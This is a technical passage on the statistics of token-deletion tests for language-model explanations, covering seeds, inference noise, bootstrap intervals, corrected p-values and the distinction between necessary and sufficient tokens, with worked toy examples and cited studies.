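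The toy model shows how this could happen. Yamauchi and colleagues measure confidence by applying the logistic function to the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival. Misclassified images probably have smaller gaps, so they sit on the steep part of the curve, where any change in the gap has a large effect on confidence. A random baseline from the general sample would have made FaithTrace look far better on errors than it was, so the baseline has to come from the error group.

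For text-only models, the closest thing to such a split is another part of Patil's study, which involved no deletions. Patil counted how often DeepSeek's written explanations mentioned the words that were important in the linear model. On AG News, the explanations of correct predictions mentioned 53 per cent of the supporting words and 15 per cent of the contradicting ones. For wrong predictions, the figures were 47 and 25 per cent. The pattern was the same on IMDb and a dataset of encyclopedia entries.

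Patil sees the contradicting words as a reason for concern about the explanations' reliability, but they could equally be a sign that the explanations are faithful. If the linear model labels a story correctly and DeepSeek doesn't, the words that led DeepSeek to the wrong label count as "contradicting" because they are evidence against the linear model's label. A faithful explanation of DeepSeek's error should mention those words. Deleting them and measuring how the probability of DeepSeek's own label changes would show which interpretation is right.

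## Random seeds, sample sizes and confidence intervals

A deletion test produces an average over a sample of texts, such as a mean fall in probability or a win rate. The average would change if the tester repeated the test with other texts and other random tokens, so a win rate of 53 per cent means little until we know how much it could vary.

### What a seed can fix

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, so recording it makes some, but not all, of the variation repeatable.

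| Source of variation | Does a recorded seed make it repeatable? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of texts | Yes | Resample the texts |
| Choice of random tokens | Yes | Draw many sets per text |
| Sampling inside LIME or SHAP | Yes | Rerun the explanation with other seeds |
| Sampled generation | Only if the model's arithmetic is repeatable too | Generate several responses |
| Inference noise | No | Send identical requests twice |
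| Prompt wording | No, because the wording is a choice | Test several wordings |

Testers should record their seeds so that other people can check the result. But rerunning the test with the same seed gives the same number, so a single seed doesn't measure how much the result varies between seeds.

LIME works from a random sample of altered texts, so two seeds can rank different words first, especially when two words have similar effects. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, suggest fixing one seed for a randomised explanation method. Every text then has a single explanation to test, but the result holds only for LIME with that seed.

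To get an interval that applies to LIME in general, the tester can run several seeds and average each text's results over them before calculating the interval. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), a study of how to split Tagalog words into tokens, does this with three training seeds and reports the spread between seeds separately. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. A 95 per cent interval based on three values extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean, so win rates of 58, 60 and 62 per cent would give 60 plus or minus 5.

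Prompt wording can matter more than any of the random choices. Basu and Chakraborty tried five wordings with GPT-2 on SST-2, and attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent. Attention beat gradients with four wordings and lost by 11.8 points with the fifth. A tester can report the gap between the best and worst wording with its own interval, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does for accuracy.

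The choice of texts also limits what the result applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues define faithfulness relative to the texts or images that a system will be used on. In their example, explanations of an animal recogniser can reasonably leave out marsupials if it is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia. Likewise, an interval calculated from film reviews applies to other film reviews, not to legal contracts.

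### Noise between identical runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero it always picks the most probable one, but its output can still vary between runs. When *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. Testers often assume that this setting makes the output the same every time. Patil, for instance, used it for reproducibility.

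The cause is usually rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digit of a sum. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results in standard floating-point arithmetic. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the shape of the batch affects the order of summation. These tiny differences can change the chosen token when the top two are almost equally probable.

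*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured inference noise in the probabilities themselves. The noise was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If misclassified texts have lower probabilities than correctly classified ones, as they often do, the noise will affect them more.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much such noise affects a test closely related to token deletion. The test replaces one token in a model's solution to a school mathematics problem with the most probable alternative. The model then finishes the solution several times from each version. A token's credit is the share of correct answers with the original token minus the share with the replacement.

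Matteson sent each batch of requests twice, seconds apart and with identical seeds. The two runs disagreed about whether the credit was positive, zero or negative for 9 to 23 per cent of the tokens that had an effect in at least one run. In a further run, the model processed the solution so far as a new prompt instead of resuming from its saved internal state. This raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. When Matteson switched to software that keeps the order of additions independent of the batch, all the runs matched exactly.

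These rates are high partly because Matteson deliberately chose tokens where the model was nearly undecided, and because the credit could take only a few values. In most of the disagreements, the credit was exactly zero in one run but not in the other. Credit switched between positive and negative across identical runs in at most 5.9 per cent of cases.

The noise also largely cancels in an average. Over 636 tokens, rereading the text shifted the mean credit by −0.011, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.006. Selecting individual tokens was much less reliable. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value in each of two identical runs. Of the tokens selected in at least one run, between 63 and 96 per cent were selected in both.

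Inference noise should have little effect on the mean drop over hundreds of texts, but it can affect a claim about one highlighted word. Matteson recommends running an identical batch twice and reporting how much the results differ.

The same caution applies to tests of generated text. A shortened prompt always has to be run from scratch, so the tester should also run the full prompt from scratch instead of reusing probabilities saved during generation. In Matteson's main runs, rerunning the text changed the log-probability of the next token by at most 0.048 in nine cases out of ten. A change of 0.048 would move a probability of 0.731 by about 0.035, which is the average fall from deleting a random word in the toy sentence.

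### From texts to an interval

The following procedure tests whether deleting a method's top tokens lowers the probability more than deleting random tokens does, and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

1. List the eligible texts, choose N of them at random with a recorded seed, and save their identifiers.
2. Run the model on each full text, fix the predicted label as the target class, and compute the explanation. Record any seed that the attribution method uses.
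3. For each text, draw M random token sets, each with as many tokens as the explanation. Derive the seed for each draw from the text's identifier and the number of the draw.
4. Delete the explanation's tokens and record the fall in probability. Do the same for each random set, and subtract its fall from the explanation's fall.
5. Average the M differences within each text, which leaves one number per text.
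6. Average these N numbers.
7. Draw N texts from the sample with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recompute the average. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

For the toy sentence, suppose M is 3 and the random words are "plot", "thin" and "acting". The differences are 0.462, 0.612 and 0.462, so the sentence contributes their mean, 0.512. Using all nine words would give 0.427, and more draws tend to bring the estimate closer to this value.

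Deriving the seeds as in step 3 prevents a skipped text from changing the random tokens for every text after it, as would happen if one generator ran through the whole dataset. Matteson derives seeds in a similar way, so that all the runs in a comparison get the same randomness.

Step 7, called a bootstrap, imitates the variation that the tester would see with new samples of texts. Basu and Chakraborty use only 200 resamples, so each end of the interval depends on about five of them. For a margin of 2.6 points, each end is uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point, which is tolerable. More resamples would locate the ends more precisely but add no data.

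A tester comparing two attribution methods should use the same random token sets and the same resampled texts for both. The confidence interval is then for the difference between the methods on the same texts, and it is usually much narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses the same resampled texts for both systems when it compares them on 49 pairs of test items.

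### Why more draws can't replace more texts

A test with 500 texts and 50 random sets per text makes 25,000 comparisons, but its sample size is still 500. The 50 comparisons on one text share the same words and explanation. If the explanation is very good on that text, it will beat nearly all 50 sets. Drawing even a million random sets for one text would measure the explanation's performance on that text very precisely, but would give very little information about its performance on other texts.

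The random draws add little to the variance of win rates. If the explanation is no better than a random set, its rank among all possible sets is equally likely to be anywhere. Ignoring ties, the text's true win rate is then equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or 0.0833. Estimating the win rate from M draws adds 1/(6M) on average, which is 0.0033 when M is 50. The total variance is 0.0867, of which the draws contribute less than 4 per cent, and the standard deviation is 0.294.

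The margin of error for the average win rate is 1.96 × 0.294 / √M, where M is the number of texts. The table shows it for several values of M.

| Draws per text (M) | Margin with 500 texts | Margin with 50 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±13.9 points |
| 10 | ±2.8 points | ±8.8 points |
| 50 | ±2.6 points | ±8.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±8.0 points |

With 50 misclassified texts, adding draws cannot bring the margin much below 8 points. If texts are plentiful, using more of them with fewer draws each gives a narrower margin for the same number of runs. Going from 500 texts with 50 draws each to 2,500 texts with 10 draws each keeps the total at 25,000 random runs and cuts the margin from 2.6 points to 1.2. Treating the 25,000 comparisons as independent would give a margin of 0.6 points, about four times too narrow for the 500-text design.

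A test also needs enough texts to be likely to detect a real effect. With the same standard deviation, it takes about 270 texts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent, and about 1,700 to detect 52 per cent. For the same chance of detection with only 50 errors, the true win rate has to be about 12 points away from 50 per cent, and with 18 errors, about 19 points away. Finding "no significant difference" on so few errors is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are no better than chance.

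### ICE's win rates just below 50 per cent

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50 per cent and "near-random" if it is between 50 and 55. LFM2's gradient scores on AG News are anti-faithful at 49.6 per cent, and its attention scores on IMDb are near-random at 50.3. However, 500 texts are too few to distinguish these two win rates.

Of the 18 English settings below 50 per cent, four are within 2.6 points of 50, and two more, both at 47.4, are at the edge of that margin. Chance could easily explain these six.

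The intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish for five settings are wider than this calculation suggests. For GPT-2's gradient scores on German texts, the win rate is 34.2 per cent and the interval runs from 28.7 to 39.7, a margin of 5.5 points. Each text's win rate is between 0 and 1, so the largest possible margin with 500 independent texts is 4.2 points, when every text is a complete win or a complete loss. The other four intervals are also too wide for 500 texts. The intervals may come from fewer texts (at most about 290 in the German case) or from a different calculation.

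If 5.5 points is the right margin, only nine of the 18 settings are clearly worse than random, so ICE's general finding holds in a weaker form.

A confidence interval calculated within one run covers only the variation in that run, and one of ICE's results shows how much this can leave out. For GPT-2's attention scores on French texts, with 20 per cent of the tokens kept, the main results give a win rate of 15.8 per cent, with an interval from 11.2 to 20.4. The experiment that varied k included the same model, language, method and percentage, but the win rate there was 49.0 per cent. The removal method can't account for the gap, because replacement gave 23.9. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the texts or the prompt.

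### How small a p-value can get

The tester can also check, for each text, whether the explanation beats random sets by more than chance. The p-value is the probability that a randomly chosen set would do at least as well as the explanation. ICE estimates it by drawing M random sets, counting those that do at least as well, adding 1, and dividing by M + 1.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why the test needs the added ones. Let B be the number of random sets, out of M, that do at least as well as the explanation. If the explanation is no better than a random set, B is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to M, so the probability that B is b or lower is exactly (b + 1)/(M + 1).

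A tester who uses b/M instead will find too many significant results. With M = 50, an explanation no better than chance gets b/M of 0.05 or less whenever b is 0, 1 or 2, which happens 3 times in 51, or 5.9 per cent of the time. The bigger problem is that b/M can be zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, in which about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance. Those zeros remain significant however strictly the researcher corrects for the number of tests. In a deletion test with 500 texts and 50 draws, about ten texts would get a zero by chance.

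With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value for M draws is 1/(M + 1), which is 0.0196 for 50 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The p-value also can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of possible token sets, because the explanation's own set is one of them. Short texts allow only a few different sets, so this limit is higher for them.

| Text length | Tokens in explanation | Possible sets | Smallest p-value |
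|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 18 | 4 | 3,060 | 0.0003 |

"Superb" has the largest effect of the nine words in the toy sentence, but its p-value is still 0.11. No single-word deletion test in that sentence can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

A tester can get too small a p-value by mistake. When calculating a win rate, it is sensible to leave the explanation's own set out of the draws to avoid ties. But if the tester then draws 50 times from the eight remaining words and none does as well as "superb", the formula gives 1/51, or 0.0196. That p-value is wrong because the 50 draws only repeat the same eight comparisons. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the draws must be distinct for the formula to be exact. With eight distinct draws, the formula correctly gives 1/9.

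### All or nothing after correction

Testing 500 texts one by one produces 500 p-values, and at a cut-off of 0.05 chance alone could make up to 25 of them significant on average. ICE uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The tester chooses the limit, q, sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last position i where the p-value is at most q × i/N. The tester then calls every result up to that position significant.

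The smallest possible p-value prevents this correction from finding a small share of significant texts. With M = 100, no p-value is below 1/101, so a position can pass only if 0.10 × i/N is at least 1/101, which means i/N must be at least 9.9 per cent. The share of significant texts is therefore either zero or at least 9.9 per cent. With M = 50, the minimum nonzero share is 19.6 per cent.

ICE's results for BERT fit this pattern. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 draws and a q of 0.10 to test four attribution methods on five datasets. The share of texts with a significant result was zero in 17 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset. In the other three it was 11.4 per cent (LIME on SST-2), 33.2 per cent (attention on IMDb) and 57.4 per cent (gradients on IMDb).

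A zero in those results doesn't mean the explanations were no better than chance. In a test of 500 texts, an explanation method could beat all 100 random sets on 49 texts, ten times as many as chance would produce, and the share of significant texts could still be zero. With one more such text, the share would be 10 per cent.

More draws reduce the problem. With M = 999, the smallest non-zero share is 1 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty report about 15 minutes per model and dataset for 500 texts and 50 draws on one graphics card, so 999 draws would take about five hours. Extra draws don't help with short texts, where the number of possible sets is the limit. To find out whether a method beats chance on average, it is simpler to test the average win rate once than to test each text separately.

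### Paired tests

When two conditions use the same texts, the tester should compare them text by text. McNemar's test does this for yes/no outcomes. It ignores the texts on which both conditions give the same outcome and checks whether the rest split evenly. The statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of texts that changed in each direction, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 0.05 level.

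In Patil's AG News study, removing supporting words instead of random ones made 276 right predictions wrong and 230 wrong predictions right. Patil reports no significance test for these counts. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 46²/506, or about 4.2, and a p-value of about 0.04. A more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, gives a statistic of 4.0 and a p-value of 0.045.

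Treating the two accuracies, 85.37 and 84.75 per cent, as coming from separate samples of 7,458 stories would hide the effect, giving a p-value of about 0.29. The paired test is more sensitive because it leaves out the stories that contribute only noise.

Still, a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence. The accuracy difference of 0.62 points has a margin of error of about 0.59, so the confidence interval almost reaches zero. If the true difference were exactly 0.62 points, a repeat with 7,458 new stories would have only about a 53 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The counts for contradicting words, 270 against 98, give a test statistic of 80, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

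Inference noise makes such a test less sensitive but doesn't bias it. If DeepSeek's answers sometimes change between identical requests, the changes add about equally to both counts, so the sum in the denominator grows but the difference, on average, does not.

McNemar's test works better on label flips than on right and wrong answers. For each text, the tester records whether deleting the explanation's tokens flips the label and whether deleting one random set does. The test's simple formula approximates the p-value, and it becomes unreliable when the two deletions give different results on only a few texts. Suppose eight texts flip only when the explanation's tokens are deleted, and two flip only when the random set is deleted. The formula gives a p-value of 0.058, but the exact value, calculated as for ten coin tosses, is 0.109. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses the exact version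 when the results differ on few texts and a cautious version otherwise.

McNemar's test and a bootstrap interval can disagree in borderline cases. *TEMPER* (2026), which tests whether emotional wording makes models worse at quantitative reasoning, found one case where McNemar's test was significant but the bootstrap interval touched zero. McNemar's test handles only one random set per text, so with M sets per text, a bootstrap over the per-text averages is the better choice.

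### Texts that belong together

The calculations so far treat the texts as independent, but texts often aren't. A dataset may contain several sentences from the same review or several questions about the same passage, and an explanation method that does well on one may do well on the others.

Suppose 500 sentences come from 100 reviews, five from each, and the results within a review have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent sentences. The 500 sentences give the same precision as about 227 independent ones, and a margin of error of 2.6 points becomes 3.8.

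The remedy is to resample whole groups, so that when the bootstrap draws a review, it takes all five sentences. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, which studies models trained to put another model's internal states into words. They tested these models by hiding one of 20 secret words in the other model. Each word was tested with 100 prompts and three questions, which gives 6,000 samples. A plain bootstrap treats these as 6,000 independent results, although there are only 20 words, so they also resampled whole words, and then words, prompts and questions together. Their main comparisons between methods came out the same way in at least 98 per cent of the resamples.

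Grouping sometimes makes a bigger difference. When Matteson measured the extra disagreement from reading the text afresh, the test statistic for one model was 7.8 with tokens treated as independent and 3.5 with tokens grouped by problem. Both results were significant, but grouping could have made a weaker result non-significant.

Repeated runs of the same text also form a group. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, ran three pairs of trials for each starting scene. McNemar's test would treat these pairs as independent and could give p-values that are too small, so the study relies on a bootstrap that keeps each scene's pairs together.

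If the claim is about datasets in general, the datasets are the sample. *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (2026) tests models on questions about eight networks. Its bootstrap first draws networks and then draws questions within each one. The interval will be wide because eight networks are limited evidence about all the others. The same applies to four text datasets.

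### Correcting for several methods and values of k

A study that tests four attribution methods at five values of k makes 20 comparisons with chance. If no method did better than chance and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 would be 64 per cent. Tests at neighbouring values of k are not independent, because the top 10 per cent of tokens are also part of the top 20 per cent. This overlap lowers the probability, but not enough to ignore the problem.

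Holm's correction limits the probability of making even one false claim. The tester compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next smallest with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The correction remains valid when the tests are correlated, though it is then stricter than necessary.

Patil's two comparisons both pass. The tiny p-value for contradicting words is below 0.025, and the 0.04 for supporting words is below 0.05. A third comparison with a larger p-value would have lowered the limit for supporting words to 0.025, and the 0.04 would have been too high.

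Whether a result stays significant after correction can depend on which tests count as one family, so the tester should define the family before seeing the results. The Tagalog study fixed two families in advance, one of 22 comparisons and one of nine, and applied Holm's correction within each. For a deletion test, the family can reasonably include every method and value of k on which the tester might base a main claim. The tester can keep it small by choosing one k for that claim and presenting the others as a check. Benjamini-Hochberg is a better choice when the tester wants a list of promising settings and can accept a few false ones.

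### Collecting more errors

A tester who deliberately samples more errors can still report an average for the model's normal use by reweighting the correct predictions and the errors to match their proportions in that use.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 texts with 90 per cent accuracy. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 50 errors, so the tester instead picks 250 texts at random from the 9,000 correct predictions and 250 from the 1,000 errors. If the win rate is 62 per cent for the correct predictions and 50 per cent for the errors, the plain average is 56 per cent, which would be the overall win rate if the model were wrong half the time. Weighting the two rates by the model's actual accuracy gives 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 50, or 60.8 per cent.

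The table compares the margins of the two designs, using the standard deviation of 0.294 throughout.

| Quantity | Random sample of 500 | 250 correct and 250 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate | ±2.6 points | ±3.3 points |
| Win rate on errors | ±8.2 points | ±3.6 points |
| Difference between the groups | ±8.6 points | ±5.2 points |

The overall figure becomes slightly less precise, and the figure for errors becomes much more precise. Finding the errors takes one model run on each of the 10,000 texts, fewer than the 25,000 runs needed for 50 random sets on each of 500 texts.

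The tester must choose the errors at random rather than pick ones that look interesting. The bootstrap should resample correct predictions and errors separately, drawing 250 of each, and apply the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to every resample. Pooling the two groups before resampling would make the number of errors vary between resamples, although the design fixed it at 250.

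## Influential, sufficient or necessary: what the results allow one to say

Testers who have run the controls might still describe the same result with claims that need different evidence. After deleting "superb" from the toy sentence, one tester might call the word influential, another might call it necessary, and a third might write that the review got its positive label because of "superb".

The table lists seven claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. The example sentences illustrate wording. Those that describe a single sentence come from the toy model, and the figures in the others are invented.

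| Claim | Test that would support it | Result that would refute it | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | Compare how often texts with and without the token get the label | Both groups get the label equally often | "Reviews that contain 'superb' get a positive label in 90 per cent of cases." |
| Influential | Delete the token and rerun the model. The change exceeds a stated threshold, such as the difference between identical runs | A change below the threshold | "Deleting 'superb' lowered the probability of positive from 0.731 to 0.269." |
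| More influential than random tokens | Do the same with random sets of equal size, over many texts | A win rate reliably at or below 50 per cent | "Under deletion, the top three tokens beat 68 per cent of random sets (interval 65 to 71)." |
| Sufficient | Keep the token and vary the rest. The output stays, and an empty text doesn't produce it | One variation that changes the output | "The label stayed positive whichever of the other eight words we deleted." |
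| Necessary for this output | Remove the token from this text and rerun the model. The output no longer occurs | The output still occurs | "Without 'superb', the model labels this sentence negative." |
| Necessary in general | Remove the token from many texts of a stated kind, and look for texts that get the output without it | One text that gets the output without the token | "Deleting 'superb' flipped the label in all 200 positive reviews that contained it." |
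| The only cause | Try every other token and set. None has the same effect | A different set with the same effect | "Of the nine words, only 'superb' flips the label when we delete it alone." |

High attention weights show only an association, which can be found without deleting any tokens. The model may ignore "superb" and respond to other words that tend to appear in the same reviews. A claim of influence requires comparing the effect of deletion with a baseline, and it is much easier to exceed the noise between identical runs than the effect of deleting random tokens.

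Sufficiency and necessity are separate properties. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines both for a fixed, trained model whose input the tester controls. A cause is sufficient if putting it in place produces the output, and necessary if the output cannot arise without it. A cause can have either property without the other, though "superb" happens to have both in the toy sentence.

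A token can have a good ERASER sufficiency score without being sufficient, because the score tests the token only with all the other text deleted. For example, if "acting" had a weight of +0.5, the probability of positive would be 0.622 with "acting" alone but 0.378 with "thin" restored.

The claim about the 200 reviews is also weaker than it sounds. All 200 flipped, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 1.5 per cent of such reviews could still be exceptions.

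### What "influenced" and "relied on" mean in recent work

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say a set of tokens influences a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. They set no threshold for "substantially", so in practice influence is a matter of degree, measured by the fall in log-probability.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a yes-or-no rule instead. They add information to a question, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, that points to a known answer. The model answers once with the information and four times without it. The information counts as influential if the first answer matches the one it points to and at most one of the reruns does. It counts as non-influential if the first answer doesn't match, or if at least three reruns do. Cases with exactly two matching reruns are not scored.

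By the definitions in the table, Zhou and colleagues' rule tests for something closer to necessity for one answer than to influence. Suppose a suggestion raises the chance of an answer from 75 to 95 per cent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' measure would show a small influence, but under Zhou and colleagues' rule the suggestion would count as non-influential about three times in four, because the model usually gives that answer without it. The rule also excludes a suggestion that pushes the model to a third answer.

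Four reruns is also a small sample. If the model gives the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the rule labels the suggestion "influential" in 31 per cent of cases, "non-influential" in 31 per cent and gives no verdict in the rest. Still, the labels seem sound for most of the cases Zhou and colleagues scored. When annotators reviewed 100 cases in which a trained model's own account contradicted the label, they questioned only eight of the labels.

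The rule exists because a user who suggests an answer and gets it back can see that the model agrees, but not whether it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked models to end each answer with a "RELIED ON" line naming the information the answer depended on. Nine of eleven frontier models named influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini named them in 71 per cent, but it also named 65 per cent of the non-influential ones. A model's statement that it relied on something is thus poor evidence that it did, at least without special training. Four smaller open models that Zhou and colleagues trained on the rerun labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50.

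### Two strong words in one review

The toy sentence can be extended to "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and moving", where "moving" has a weight of +2.

| Words deleted | z | p(positive) | Fall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.953 | – | positive |
| "superb" | 1 | 0.731 | 0.222 | positive |
| "moving" | 1 | 0.731 | 0.222 | positive |
| Both | −1 | 0.269 | 0.684 | negative |

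Neither word is necessary for the positive label, because the label stays positive when we delete either one alone. Both are still influential, since a fall of 0.222 is about six times the average for a single word of this sentence. At least one of the two is necessary, and of the 55 possible pairs of words, this is the only one whose deletion flips the label.

Each additional strong word for a label reduces the effect of deleting any of the others. With a third word of weight +2, deleting any one of the three lowers the probability by only 0.041, so a small fall can mean either that the model doesn't use the word or that the input contains plenty of other evidence for the same label.

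Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how such redundancy affects models that read long documents. A percentage in a chart, for example, often appears again in the text below it or in a summary. The researchers gave each model six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it. In one run they masked the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, and in another they masked every location where they had found the fact.

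Of the initially correct answers, 76 to 94 per cent stayed correct when one location of the fact was masked, but only 20 to 53 per cent did when all locations were masked. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers were unchanged by the single mask but became incorrect under the full one. A tester who used only the single mask would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4 to 10 per cent of answers.

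These percentages come from 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because they had copies, so they don't measure how common redundancy is. In a separate count on a benchmark of long documents, Yuan and colleagues found that about a fifth of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the listed evidence.

"Controlling token-deletion tests of explanations for language models" distinguishes three questions that a masking test can seem to answer at once. Masking one location where a fact appears shows whether that location is necessary, and masking all of them shows whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of masks shows which copy the model actually read. Likewise, no deletion in the longer toy sentence could show whether the label "came from" "superb" or "moving", a question that hardly makes sense in an additive model.

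Redundancy also affects benchmarks built by deletion. DocAttriBench, which tests whether models can point to their evidence, selects the correct region by masking page elements one at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. It retained 68 per cent of the questions without copies and 37 per cent of the questions with copies. Yuan and colleagues had no access to the filtering records, so the cause is uncertain, but the benchmark contains few of the questions on which single deletions mislead most.

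The obvious remedy is to delete the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search the document for other passages that establish the same fact, then masked the whole set. In three models, survival fell from 76–86 per cent to 32–38 per cent. Masking the copies that annotators had marked lowered it to 20–24 per cent, so the automatic search had missed some. A simpler rule, masking every block that contains the key number, lowered survival further, but it masked three times the area and often removed unrelated text.

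### Words that matter only in combination

Two words can be so redundant that neither seems to matter when deleted alone. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting "doctor" changes the story little because the model can guess it from "patient", and deleting "patient" changes it little for the same reason. According to the paper, a method that deletes one word at a time would rank "his" as the most important word.

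Their alternative looks for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original output. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search starts from the tokens with the steepest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps one token in the set for one outside it, and keeps the swap if the probability falls further. This can find "doctor" and "patient" as a pair. But the search may stop before it finds the best set, and it doesn't rule out other sets that work as well, so it can't show that the tokens it finds are the only cause.

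In the opposite case, evidence counts only when both parts are present. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give the example "I hate women" in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A good hate-speech classifier should not react to "women" alone, so the word should be far from sufficient. But it should be close to necessary, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

A single importance score can't show whether a word is sufficient or necessary for a classifier's output. Suppose a text contains two relevant words. One classifier might output 1 if either word is present, and another only if both are.

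| | Either word is enough | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Is each word sufficient? | yes | no |
| Is each word necessary for this output? | no | yes |
| SHAP score of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When SHAP adds the words one at a time, the first word added gets all the credit with the first classifier, and the last word added gets all of it with the second. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so both words score 0.5 with both classifiers. The scores alone therefore don't show whether deleting one word would change the output. A deletion test and a keep-only test each show this in one run.

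Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, apply the same logic to models that take two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. They run the model on both inputs together and on each alone, and note which single inputs reproduce the joint answer. Because there are only two inputs, removing one is the same as keeping the other, so these runs test sufficiency and necessity together. If each input alone reproduces the joint answer, the result is EITHER, meaning that each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If neither does, the result is BOTH, meaning that each is necessary and neither is sufficient. A text with many tokens needs separate deletion and keep-only tests.

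Ten models named the genres of films, and the outcome was BOTH for 38 per cent of the films. The models also stated what they would have answered from each input alone, and these statements implied BOTH for only 14 per cent. The statements implied that the plot summary settled the answer on its own for 49 per cent of films, but it did so for only 26 per cent in the actual runs.

The rule for the EITHER label makes no use of a run with neither input, so a model that would give the same answer with no evidence gets EITHER, although neither input affected the answer. This may partly explain one of Javadov and colleagues' odder results. In a set of driving questions, 59 per cent of the runs were labelled EITHER, although the decisive evidence was always in one of two groups of camera views. The same weakness matters for token tests, so the table requires a run on an empty text for any claim of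 sufficiency.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Balkır and colleagues turn both properties into probabilities over texts similar to the one in question:

necessity of a word = the probability that changing the word changes the label, among similar texts that contain it and have the same label

sufficiency of a word = the probability that putting the word in produces the label, among similar texts that lack it and have the other label

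We can calculate the necessity and sufficiency of "superb" in the longer toy sentence if we take the similar texts to be the versions with "moving", "thin", both or neither deleted. All four are positive. Without "superb", two stay positive, one becomes negative and one scores exactly 0.5, so the word's necessity is 0.25, or 0.5 if we count the tie as a change. Adding "superb" back to the only negative version makes it positive, so its sufficiency is 1.

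For real classifiers, Balkır and colleagues mask random groups of words and have a language model fill the gaps. They trained that model only on harmless posts so that the new words would not be hateful. They use about 100 altered texts per word and give more weight to those closer to the original. To save computation, they drop the conditions on the label, so their scores only approximate the definitions.

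The comparison with SHAP shows that a single score can omit information. The table gives the average scores for the word "Muslims" in hateful test sentences, for two classifiers trained on different datasets of abusive posts.

| Classifier | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Neutral or kind sentences about Muslims labelled abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta data | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson data | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

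SHAP scores the word almost identically for the two classifiers. But for the first one, mentioning Muslims is often enough to trigger the label, and it misjudges harmless sentences more than three times as often as the second. Across all six classifiers and both groups tested, women and Muslims, higher sufficiency generally went with more of these errors. This is good evidence that the difference matters in practice, though the test sentences came from short templates.

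Necessity and sufficiency also differ within a model's written reasoning. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measured a token's necessity by removing its internal contribution from the full reasoning, and its sufficiency by adding that contribution to a run without any reasoning. On 100 solutions to mathematics problems, the two measures captured largely different aspects of importance. Neither can replace the other, and a study that reports only comprehensiveness provides no evidence about sufficiency.

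### Why a 60 per cent flip rate does not show necessity

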